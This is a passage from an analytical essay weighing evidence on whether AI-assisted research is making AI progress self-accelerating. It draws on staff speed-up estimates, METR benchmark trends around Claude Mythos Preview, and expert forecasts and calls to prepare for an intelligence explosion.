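*My picture of the present in AI* gives the lowest estimate and explains the gap in the same way as Cotra. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are only one source of progress. The gain shrinks at each step, as in the bottleneck calculation. This makes an explosion harder to start, though a tenfold speed-up of labour could still double the pace.

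Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound and that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The staff's own estimates do not clearly support this. They put the speed-up at about fourfold in March 2026 and about twelvefold in the autumn. Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year, or some 17 points over those seven months. The speed-up therefore grew by roughly 7 per cent per point, which is no higher than the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for the earlier period and well below their 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Staff impressions are poor data, and Anthropic's points may not match Epoch AI's exactly, but the comparison shows that a large speed-up can occur even when the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

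METR's figures also describe Anthropic while its staff and computing power were growing. Under those conditions, progress can double in speed and then settle at the new rate. Acceleration would be self-sustaining only if the pace kept rising after Anthropic stopped hiring and buying processors, and no company has tried that.

### A lasting trend or a single jump

Sceptics question whether the benchmark trend has changed. Much of the rise in Anthropic's scores came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to Epoch AI's independent ones, which would exaggerate the jump. It cites Ramez Naam, who tried to correct for this by using a Claude Opus model to convert the Mythos score to the public scale. Mythos may also have been an unusually large model, trained with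 more computing power than the earlier trend would predict. If that explains the jump, progress would slow again once computing power returned to its trend.

METR's data include models that Anthropic had not released, and these make a single jump less plausible. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit one large jump with no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased ones do not. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits an intermediate explanation, in which a jump at Mythos was followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A lasting increase of that size would still be substantial, but it would leave less for AI-assisted research to explain than a 1.9-fold increase would.

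Naam's objection is a good reason not to rely on one company's index, especially since the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. But even 1.4 is faster than the historical trend, so the objection does not show that the acceleration is an illusion.

### What researchers expect

Researchers inside the companies have generally reported larger effects than outsiders expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Insiders see unreleased models and failed experiments, but they are not always good judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, for how it framed its questions, and for counting a missing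 answer as a "no".

Forecasts have varied widely too. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. The two questions differ, since such a system might still improve its successors slowly.

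Clark later co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues with OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and others. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and think an explosion is plausible enough that governments should prepare for it now. They also judge that the gains from automation were still too small to set one off when they wrote. To find out how close an explosion is, they want companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.
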